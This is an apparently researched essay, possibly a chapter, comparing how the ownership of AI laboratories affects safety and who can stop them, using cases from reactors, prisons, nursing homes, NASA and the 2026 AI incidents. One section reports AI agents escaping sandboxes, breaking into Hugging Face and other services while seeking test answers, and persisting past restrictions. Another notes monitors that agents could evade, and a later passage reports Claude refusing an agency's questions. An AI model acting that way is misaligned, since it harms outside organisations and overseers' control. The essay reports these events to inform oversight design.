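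Even that result counts against the view that profit makes owners careless. However, most of the sellers were investor-owned utilities, so the reactors had private shareholders both before and after the sale. The study compares owners who could pass their costs on to customers with owners who couldn't. That is closer to comparing a cost-reimbursed operator of an AI laboratory with an equity-run laboratory than to comparing either with public employees. The data also can't show whether a meltdown became more or less likely. Hausman assumes that fewer small failures mean a lower risk of disaster, which is plausible but hard to check.

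### Prisons paid by the day

Mississippi has both state-run and private prisons, so it allows a more direct comparison of public and private management. It paid its private prisons a daily rate for each occupied bed, which gave them a reason to keep prisoners longer.

Comparing prisoners in private and public prisons could mislead, because a state may send different people to each. The economist Anita Mukherjee told the American Economic Association in an interview that Mississippi had filled its private prisons in sudden waves, which let her compare prisoners' experience before and after each wave. In *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (2021), she found that prisoners in private prisons served 90 extra days. Another of her estimates is an increase of 4.8% of the average sentence. The extra days cost the state about half of what it had saved by using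 private prisons.

Mukherjee linked the delays to conduct violations, which can prevent a prisoner's early release and were more common in the private prisons. The private prisons may have been worse run and had more trouble, or their guards may have written up behaviour that state guards would have ignored. Either would be a quality failure that the contract didn't prevent.

The study is evidence against paying contractors by the day as much as against private management. Mississippi's contractors gained from every additional day as well as from spending less. A state that paid an AI laboratory's operator for each hour of computing would give it a similar incentive to prolong training runs. An operator paid a small, mostly fixed fee would have much less reason to do so.

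### Nursing homes under private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually try to sell them at a profit within several years. They owned less than 1% of American nursing homes in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied nursing home patients whose care was paid for by Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. Homes owned by private equity firms took in healthier patients, which made their raw death rates misleadingly low. The study corrected for this using the distance between patients and nearby homes. People tend to choose a home close by, so distance affects who owns the home they enter but doesn't depend much on how ill they are.

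With this correction, private equity ownership of nursing homes raised mortality by 11%, or about 111 deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined, which helps to explain the deaths. According to NBER, management fees rose and patients' mobility got worse. An earlier version of the study found a 10% increase in deaths during a stay and the 90 days after it, according to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021).

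The 11% applies to short-term patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and it may differ for others. The study also compares private equity firms with other for-profit owners, not with public homes, so it provides no direct evidence about public employment. It does suggest that quality can fall when owners have a stronger or more short-term interest in profit, even if the previous owners also wanted profit. That is relevant to AI companies whose managers can sell their shares before anyone discovers the harm from a careless release.

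| | Reactors | Prisons | Nursing homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Independent power companies and price-regulated utilities | Private and state-run prisons in Mississippi | Private equity firms and other for-profit owners |
| Main result | 10% better operating performance, with no visible loss of safety | 90 extra days in prison and more conduct violations | 11% higher mortality |
| Who can see a failure | The regulator, which can close the plant | Mainly the prison's own staff | Inspectors on occasional visits, and families in part |
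| What a failure costs the owner | Large lost sales while the plant is shut | Little, since a longer stay brings in more money | Often little in the short run |

### Why reactors were different

Suppose a repair would close a reactor for one day, and skipping it might lead to a breakdown that closes the reactor for 60 days. An owner who cares only about sales should still make the repair if skipping it raises the chance of that breakdown by more than one in 60. The safer choice is then also the more profitable one, because the owner pays for the breakdown.

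A regulator can create the same incentive where a breakdown would not. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected reactors more often and demanded more detailed reports. According to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, this led in the late 1980s to shutdowns of several years at plants the agency considered unsafe. Anyone who bought a reactor a decade later knew that the agency might do this again. Hausman thinks her result depends on a regulator strong enough to close plants. She warns that it might not hold for a plant near the end of its life, which has few future sales to protect.

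Some evidence suggests that scrutiny before a plant opens also improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with 10% longer operating-licence reviews went on to have about 4% fewer reportable safety events. The result held under many statistical controls, but reactors with long reviews may still have differed in ways the data did not capture.

However, the profit motive leads owners to protect only what they stand to lose. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* points out that after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, American reactor owners spent many millions of dollars on portable pumps and generators that would help prevent a meltdown and so save the reactor. They spent nothing on filters that would reduce the radiation reaching their neighbours after a meltdown, when the reactor would already be worthless. The Union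 is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, but its example fits the owners' financial incentives, because the law limits what they must pay victims and a filter would therefore mostly save other people money.

An AI company has a similar reason to guard its model weights, because they are its most valuable asset. It has less reason to pay for precautions that would mainly protect hospitals or banks from misuse of the model.

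### Columbia

Public employees may neglect safety to protect deadlines, budgets and reputations, even though they have no shares to protect. In February 2003 NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had asked for military satellite pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests.

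NASA, the US space agency, promised Congress in 2001 that it would launch an important section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and the date was supposed to restore confidence. NASA employees complained to the accident investigators about the pressure to meet it, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick writes that the investigators also noted a 40% fall in the shuttle's budget and workforce in the 1990s, and concluded that cost and schedule had taken priority over safety.

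In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the shuttle's managers and engineers as overconfident and often bureaucratic, following complicated regulations instead of asking whether the shuttle was safe. The board had expected to find a strong safety organisation, because an inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 had criticised NASA for a "silent safety" system that lacked staff, independence and authority. Instead, the board found that much the same weaknesses had returned.

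Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to the board's summary in Spaceflight Now, it wanted an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's requirements and decide when to allow exceptions, and a separate safety organisation with real power over the programme.

At NASA, the officials who should have refused harmful cost cuts were under pressure from the agency's leaders and Congress to stay on schedule. A government that has promised voters a national AI model by the end of the year could put its laboratory under the same pressure.

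The shuttle accident shows that a laboratory can neglect safety when nobody in charge owns a share of it, but it is limited as evidence beyond that. Private contractors did much of the routine work on the shuttle, although NASA officials ran the missions and decided how to respond to the foam strike. An accident inquiry also starts from a failure, so it can't show how often public agencies are careless or whether a company would have done better. Los Alamos had accidents under both non-profit and for-profit management, so a fee-paid operator isn't reliably safer either.

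### AI agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 several private laboratories lost control of AI agents during tests. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Laboratories usually test dangerous skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet.

In the most serious known case, in July, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a lawsuit that Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had also broken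 into four other services.

OpenAI traced much of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release. In many of its training experiments, OpenAI had given the model no internet access and no way to communicate with other agents, but the agents found ways around both limits. OpenAI said another internal model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier systems would stop.

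In similar failures at Anthropic, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations three times during security tests, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an article by a manager at a security company. In some of the year's incidents, agents broke through a working barrier. In others, a misconfigured sandbox gave the models a route to the internet, although their testers had told them they were in a simulation. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case at Anthropic in September.

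OpenAI then slowed its own work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September another research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

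During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that none of these routes was trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

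In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that neither organisation had verified the repairs.

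### What the incidents reveal about shares

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, he blamed a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). According to his complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

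No court has ruled on these allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the 80 incidents are losses of control that OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. Comparing them with Anthropic's four cases does not show that OpenAI is 20 times as careless, because the four cases all involved access to other organisations' systems, and a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents.

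The attack does have features we would expect from the ownership model. Testing a sandbox properly takes time and computing power that a company could spend on training, and part of the damage fell on Hugging Face and its customers, who had no say in the test. But the agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. Even a company that cared only about its shareholders would have wanted to prevent that, so at least part of the failure looks like a mistake rather than a profitable shortcut.

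The pauses are just as hard to interpret. They delayed work that OpenAI's shareholders were paying for, and no public source shows that a regulator ordered them, which counts against the idea that managers who own shares will never stop. But OpenAI paused after the harm had become public, when it could expect lawsuits, worried customers and stricter laws if it carried on as before, so shareholders may well have gained from a short pause. The model's prediction is about precautions that outsiders can't see, such as how thoroughly the company tested its sandboxes in the spring, before anything had gone wrong.

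A stronger test would compare a public-employee laboratory, a contractor-operated one and an equity-run one that were otherwise alike, training equally capable agents and giving them the same kinds of task. No public laboratory works at the frontier, so no one can make this comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it doesn't train them and faces fewer of the same dangers. The 2026 incidents therefore show that equity-run laboratories can fail badly and can also stop, but not whether public employees would have failed less often or stopped sooner.

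California's lawsuit could make such failures more expensive. The state seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI, but a court could count far more violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from unsafe practices. That might cost much more, but it would be difficult to work out how much profit a badly monitored test had produced, especially at a company that is losing money.

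### Safety work that outsiders can measure

Who owns a laboratory matters less when outsiders can measure a safety task and stop a laboratory that does it badly. They can do this for much of the work at a reactor, and could do it for several tasks at an AI laboratory.

| Task | What an outside inspector could measure | What the measure would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping agents in a sandbox | Whether skilled people or other agents can get out within a set time | Routes that only a more capable model would find |
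| Monitoring agents | The share of planted violations that the monitors catch | Misbehaviour unlike anything the inspector planted |
| Keeping intruders out | How long a hired team needs to reach the model weights | Attackers with more time or help from an employee |
| Repairing known faults | The number of days until an outsider confirms the repair | Faults that nobody has found |
| Reporting incidents | How many incidents in the laboratory's records it reported, and how quickly | Incidents that left no record |

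Companies and outside testers already do some of this testing. OpenAI's agents tested its sandboxes in September, and METR and Redwood looked for holes in its monitoring. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the security start-up Cathedral had used agents to find ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic confirmed that the access was real but limited. Cathedral sells security, so it had a reason to publicise the result, and business systems are not the same as model weights. Still, a government could commission the same exercise every few months to see whether break-ins were taking longer.

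Planted violations give the most useful numbers on how well monitors detect forbidden actions. Suppose an inspector secretly inserts 300 forbidden actions into an agent's records and the monitors catch every one. If the planted actions resemble real ones, the inspector can be 95% confident that the monitors miss no more than about 1% of them. One missed case in 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. A laboratory could prepare for planted cases it recognised, so the inspector would have to keep changing them.

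A failed inspection also has to cost something. Computing cost Anthropic roughly $4.5 million an hour in the third quarter of 2026. If a regulator closed a company of that size completely, each idle hour would cost far more than the $120,000 a reactor owner loses. A ban on training alone would cost less, because the company could use some of the chips to serve customers, but shareholders would still lose money immediately.

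Public employees would not lose their own money while the chips stood idle. A cost-reimbursed operator would lose little unless its fee or its next contract depended on the inspection. So where safety is easy to measure and the regulator is strong, an equity-run laboratory might respond faster than the other two, much as the independent reactor owners shortened their outages without any visible loss of safety. A state could put similar pressure on a public laboratory by making its director's job depend on passing the inspection.

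Tying bonuses to these measures would be a mistake because staff would then neglect dangers that no inspector had thought of, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. A laboratory could instead be required to meet a minimum standard on every task before starting a large training run, with no reward for exceeding it.

Some of the most important work would remain outside any such standard. An inspector can count the hours testers spent looking for a dangerous ability, but can't measure how imaginative they were or tell whether they stopped when the results became inconvenient. Ordinary testing also can't rule out very rare failures. To be 95% confident that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one task in a million, a laboratory would need about three million trials without a disaster, under conditions that matched real use. And no standard can specify when a director should give up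 a promising training run because its early results are worrying. It therefore still matters whether the people making these decisions gain from going ahead.

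## Who can stop a publicly backed laboratory

If the people who run a laboratory gain from going ahead, somebody else has to be able to stop them. Supporters of public laboratories expect the state to do this, while opponents ask who would stop the state.

### The case against state laboratories

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full state ownership of AI companies, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and "soft" nationalisation, in which the state takes shares or part of the profits. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, because many firms try different things and the bad ones fail. If the government owned AI companies, officials would instead choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer also sees a danger to free speech. A government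 that owned a popular chatbot, for example, could influence what the chatbot told people about the government. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

History partly supports him. When Britain's Post Office ran the telephone network, households could wait months for a line. But the US Defense Department paid for the research network that grew into the internet, so state control doesn't always hold a technology back.

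In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) expects nationalised laboratories to be slower and less capable, because bureaucracies reward caution and accountability more than trial and error. He rejects the comparison with nuclear power because a government can secure a reactor, but knowledge of how to build AI has already spread to thousands of researchers and into models that anyone can download. He wants the state to regulate AI rather than build it. He concedes that the case for public ownership is strongest for frontier models, and that nationalised laboratories might build safer ones.

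Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that the state would regulate AI well. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) discusses a central regulator, but much of his argument also applies to a state laboratory. He argues that AI companies would know more than the officials supervising them and would gradually shape the rules. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies would lobby the same officials to protect their work from AI. A single authority gives all these groups one place to apply pressure, and so would a single state laboratory. Ball also expects Congress to underfund any such body, as it has underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support the controls.

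Ball proposes letting the government license several private bodies to certify AI companies. Companies that volunteered for certification would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Competing certifiers might keep up with the technology better than one agency could. But a company could look for the most lenient certifier. Ball recognises this danger and tries to limit it. Protecting companies from these lawsuits would also weaken liability, which can make shareholders take harm to outsiders into account.

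### One project or several

Some proposals would go beyond founding a public laboratory and merge all the leading laboratories. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a version in which the US government directly controls the whole project, perhaps under the Defense Production Act.

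Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains how a merger of this kind would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rivals, and rivals are among the few people with both the knowledge and the motive to expose its misconduct. Without competition, it would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to work with weaker AI. It would also become closer to the government, because the president would deal with one project instead of several. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power, perhaps after secretly training its models to be loyal to them.

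A charter could limit these dangers, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But Forethought points out that the government could drop such a rule. A company in a competitive market has a stronger reason to keep serving its customers, because it may not survive otherwise.

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks merging the laboratories into a single project would probably do more harm than good, but it is very unsure. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies and might make the model weights harder to steal, but China would try harder to steal them and would probably speed up its own work. Two of Forethought's other essays are more favourable to governments. *AGI and World Government* gives reasons to prefer a temporary project led by a coalition of democracies, and *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours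 an international project, despite some concern about bureaucracy and concentrated power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers AI companies with investors around the world and suggests this may be a reason to resist nationalisation.

Forethought mainly objects to having only one laboratory, whoever owns it. A public laboratory that works alongside private ones, as the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) would, adds experts who could check the companies' claims. The objection applies much more strongly to Belfield's allied partnership, which would eventually absorb its rivals.

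### Executives whom nobody elected

The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, whose argument Khanna summarises, favour nationalising parts of the AI industry. They worry that a few companies will build systems that whole economies depend on, then use their economic strength to gain political power. Voters can't dismiss the head of OpenAI or Anthropic. At Anthropic, outside shareholders can't easily do so either, because the founders hold a special class of share.

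Several of the companies' own leaders helped make this case in September 2026, when they said that AI was advancing too fast and that no company could slow it down alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Say No?* no leading laboratory that had described anyone outside the company with the power to stop it.

Elections are a slow remedy, though. A laboratory can train several generations of models during one presidential term, so a democratic government also needs ways to intervene between elections.

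### The brakes on each structure

The table lists the main ones. Several can expose a problem but can't stop the work.

| Brake | Could it halt a training run? | How would it learn of the run? | What secrecy removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget vote | Yes, if the state pays, but often not until the next budget | Budget requests and hearings | Public debate, and details for most legislators |
| Minister or agency head | Yes, in a public-employee or contractor-operated laboratory; elsewhere only with a legal power or special share | Reports from the director or operator | Independent advice on those reports |
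| Audit office or inspector general | No | Records and interviews | Published findings, and sometimes access |
| Information law | No | Requests from journalists and citizens | Almost everything |
| Court | Yes, if someone entitled to sue brings a case | Evidence from both sides | Evidence, and sometimes the whole case |
| Board | Yes | Reports from managers | Information for directors without clearance |
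| Shareholder vote | Indirectly, by replacing directors | Company filings | Details of classified work |
| Regulator | Only if the law lets it | Inspections and required reports | Any power over exempt defence work |
| Embedded evaluator | Not under the companies' current promises | Daily work inside the laboratory | The freedom to publish |
| Whistleblower | No | Direct knowledge | The freedom to go to the press |

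A legislature can end a project by refusing to pay for it. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that an outside operator was building in Texas, after spending about $2 billion. But an AI laboratory could finish a training run while legislators were still debating whether to cut its funding. An equity-run laboratory could also continue without public money if it had enough customers and investors.

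Secrecy can help a project survive a budget vote. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Defense Department programme for searching large amounts of personal data. But Congress allowed some of the work to continue in secret, and the journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts had moved to the National Security Agency under new names.

A minister can act faster and, if the laboratory's staff are public employees, can order managers to stop, either directly or through the board. Energy Department operating contracts contain a safety clause that lets an official stop all or part of the work when the operator endangers people or the environment. A contract for an AI laboratory could include a similar clause covering dangerous training runs. These powers don't help if the minister is the one demanding speed, as NASA's leaders did before the loss of the space shuttle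 Columbia.

In an equity-run laboratory, a minister has only the powers that a law, a contract or a special share provides. No US law clearly lets an agency halt a private company's training run. The export restrictions of June 2026 affected who could use a model that Anthropic had already trained.

Auditors and inspectors general can examine a public laboratory in detail, but they can only recommend that it stop. Their independence also has limits. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The defence secretary may also block some investigations by the department's inspector general to protect secrets, as long as he tells Congress.

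Citizens can usually learn more about public laboratories than private ones through freedom of information laws. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies. It also covers many records held by the contractors that run the Energy Department's laboratories, because their contracts make those records government property. It doesn't cover private AI companies directly. But governments can exempt public bodies from these laws, as Britain did with ARIA, a public agency that funds risky research.

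Courts can stop a state-owned body if it breaks the law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority from completing a nearly finished dam because the dam threatened a protected fish. Congress exempted the dam from the law the following year. A citizen would find it harder to sue over an AI training run, since no statute specifies which runs are too dangerous and the citizen might not know one was taking place.

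### Boards, regulators and insiders

A board with the power to dismiss a laboratory's chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's non-profit board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at stake, and he was back within five days. The board of a laboratory staffed by public employees could face a similar revolt if the researchers were hard to replace. Where a contractor runs the laboratory, the state can replace the contractor, but this can take years, as it did at Los Alamos.

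A regulator has an advantage over a board because it doesn't depend on the laboratory's staff to keep the business running. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and this power could also apply to state-owned developers. But the act doesn't cover AI systems used only for defence or national security, and each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies.

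In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI promised to match it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with bank supervision and find that the evaluators lack three things bank supervisors have: pay that the bank can't cut off, known steps for moving from a question to a warning to an order, and the power to force the bank to act, for example by blocking a dividend. Evaluators would work inside the AI company and perhaps have a right to publish, but they would have no power to stop anything the company does.

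Even bank supervisors don't always use their powers. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

When formal oversight fails, outsiders may depend on an employee to tell them about a problem. Employees who speak out can risk losing their shares. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it. Since January 2026, California has protected AI company staff who report catastrophic risks, but the protection mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. US government employees can take secret information to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but may go to prison for giving it to a newspaper.

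### Testing whether a stop is real

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every laboratory, company and ministry that builds or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop the work, and who answers for letting it continue?
2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI systems build new AI faster than anyone can check it?

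An answer to the question of who can stop a publicly backed laboratory counts only if it includes a named person, a date and a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also include a way to stop the laboratory that somebody has used or tested, or an acknowledgement that nobody has used or tested one.

Los Alamos is a fairly good example of a laboratory whose own managers can stop its work. They halted work across the laboratory in 2004 and in the main plutonium building in 2013. Both halts came after serious safety failures, so they don't show that managers would act early enough.

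OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, which is evidence that it can halt its own work. But the company decided when to stop and when to resume, so it still has no good answer to the question of who outside the company could stop it. Britain's AI Security Institute can check a model and publish what it finds, but it can't order a company to change anything.

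EFAI has no director and has published no voting rules, so it is not yet clear who would stop a training run. The design for a European CERN for AI is clearer about who decides, but its outside experts could only advise.

To answer the third question, a laboratory would publish how long it took to build each model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. It would also say in advance which checks it must finish before the next major step. The attack on Hugging Face shows why the timing matters. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the agents carried on for two months before an audit in July showed the engineers its importance.

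These numbers would be easy to manipulate, a weakness noted in the paper. A laboratory could start the building clock late or define the review narrowly. Nobody has tried the whole scheme on an AI laboratory, and three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in its adoption. Still, the questions take little effort to answer. The paper also includes a useful rule for secret laboratories, which lets a government classify the contents of a decision record but not its existence. A legislature could make this rule a condition of funding.

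### When the state owns what it regulates

A government that regulates its own laboratory would have a conflict of interest, because it would want the laboratory to succeed but would also have to decide when the laboratory's work was too dangerous.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had conflicting duties for 20 years. A 1954 law required it to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety, and it also ran the country's nuclear weapons programme. The officials developing new reactors controlled much of the money for safety research. In 1972 and 1973 the commission held long hearings on the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. Scientists from its own laboratories testified that the evidence for these systems was weaker than the commission claimed. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had pressed for more attention to safety, lost his post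 in 1973.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act moved the commission's regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research, promotion and weapons work to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

An independent regulator can restrain a state-owned company. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut down all its operating reactors in 1985 because of safety problems, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not let the first of them restart until 1988.

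But Congress left most of the weapons laboratories outside the new regulator's control, so the Energy Department continued to judge the safety of its own sites. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to inspect them. The energy secretary must respond publicly to the board's recommendations but can reject them. A state AI laboratory might end up in the same position if its government exempted defence work from AI regulation.

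Governments also seem to have trouble regulating one another. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how often public and private facilities in the United States broke the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, and how often regulators punished them. The study covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities.

| | Public facilities compared with private ones |
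|---|---|
| **Power plants and hospitals (clean air)** | |
| Out of compliance | 9% more likely |
| High-priority violation | 20% more likely |
| Fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| **Water utilities (drinking water)** | |
| Health violations | 14% more |
| Monitoring violation | 29% more likely |
| Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

Konisky and Teodoro explain this through politics. A private plant can often pay for new equipment by raising prices or accepting lower profits. A public one may have to ask voters for higher taxes or charges, so it has more reason to delay. It can also ask politicians to protect it from the regulator. Fines have less effect on it because no shareholder loses money.

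The study directly compares public and private facilities, so it is more relevant to public ownership than the research on reactors that utilities sold. But most of the public facilities belonged to cities and other local bodies, while state or federal agencies enforced the law. A national AI laboratory could be closer to its regulator, since the same ministers might oversee both. On the other hand, there would be only one such laboratory, and journalists and legislators would watch it more closely than a town's waterworks. The smallest differences in enforcement also matter little in practice.

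If a regulator fined a state laboratory $100 million, the money would move from one public account to another, and the legislature might reimburse the laboratory. Closing the laboratory for a month or dismissing its director would be harder to offset.

Partial state ownership creates a weaker version of the same conflict, because the state's shares may lose value if a regulator delays a profitable release. The separate wealth fund that Kalash proposes would reduce the conflict, but the finance ministry would still notice the loss.

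### Can a laboratory refuse its government?

A laboratory may also need to stop the government from using its models in certain ways. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the company objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

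When the talks failed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, dates the formal notice to 4 March and calls the designation unprecedented against an American company. Besides affecting Anthropic's own contracts, the designation meant the government could forbid military contractors to use Claude in their work.

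The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a senior fellow, he asked how Anthropic could be both dangerous enough to expel and important enough to commandeer.

Hegseth issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August a California judge ruled one unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Winning one case was enough for the government to keep Claude out of military supply chains.

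The appeals court decided that the second law requires no hostile motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if a model refused during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required a hostile motive.

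The court also relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory send updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Almost any AI model supplier could do the same, so the ruling gives the Pentagon a strong position in negotiations with Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, MeriTalk reported. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and argued that he had found his reasons afterwards. They also warned that companies would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse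 thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Anthropic has so far been able to refuse. It lost military business, but it had plenty of other customers and sold shares to the public in November. The day after its shares began trading, Pentagon official Emil Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A smaller company, or one that depended on the government for most of its income, might have given in.

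Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that Anthropic's structure also made refusal more likely. A trust that exists to protect Anthropic's safety mission can appoint most of the company's directors, which makes it hard to justify a controversial contract by the money it would bring. OpenAI's non-profit parent can spend the company's profits on charity, so OpenAI can present the same contract as a way to fund charitable work. The argument is plausible, but it rests on two companies whose leaders also have different views.

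The other two structures would make refusal harder. The managers of a public-employee laboratory could object, resign or refuse an illegal order, but they couldn't forbid the government from using its own model for lawful purposes. An outside operator could give up its contract, but the state would keep the model and look for someone else to run the site.

That may be how a democracy should work. If a company can decide which lawful operations the army may carry out, its executives exercise public power without being elected. A legislature could settle this better by banning particular uses of AI for every supplier and every public laboratory. Until it does, a private company's refusal may be one of the few limits on what the government can do with AI, and a government that owned all the leading laboratories would not face that limit.

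### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on the safety of what they called "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

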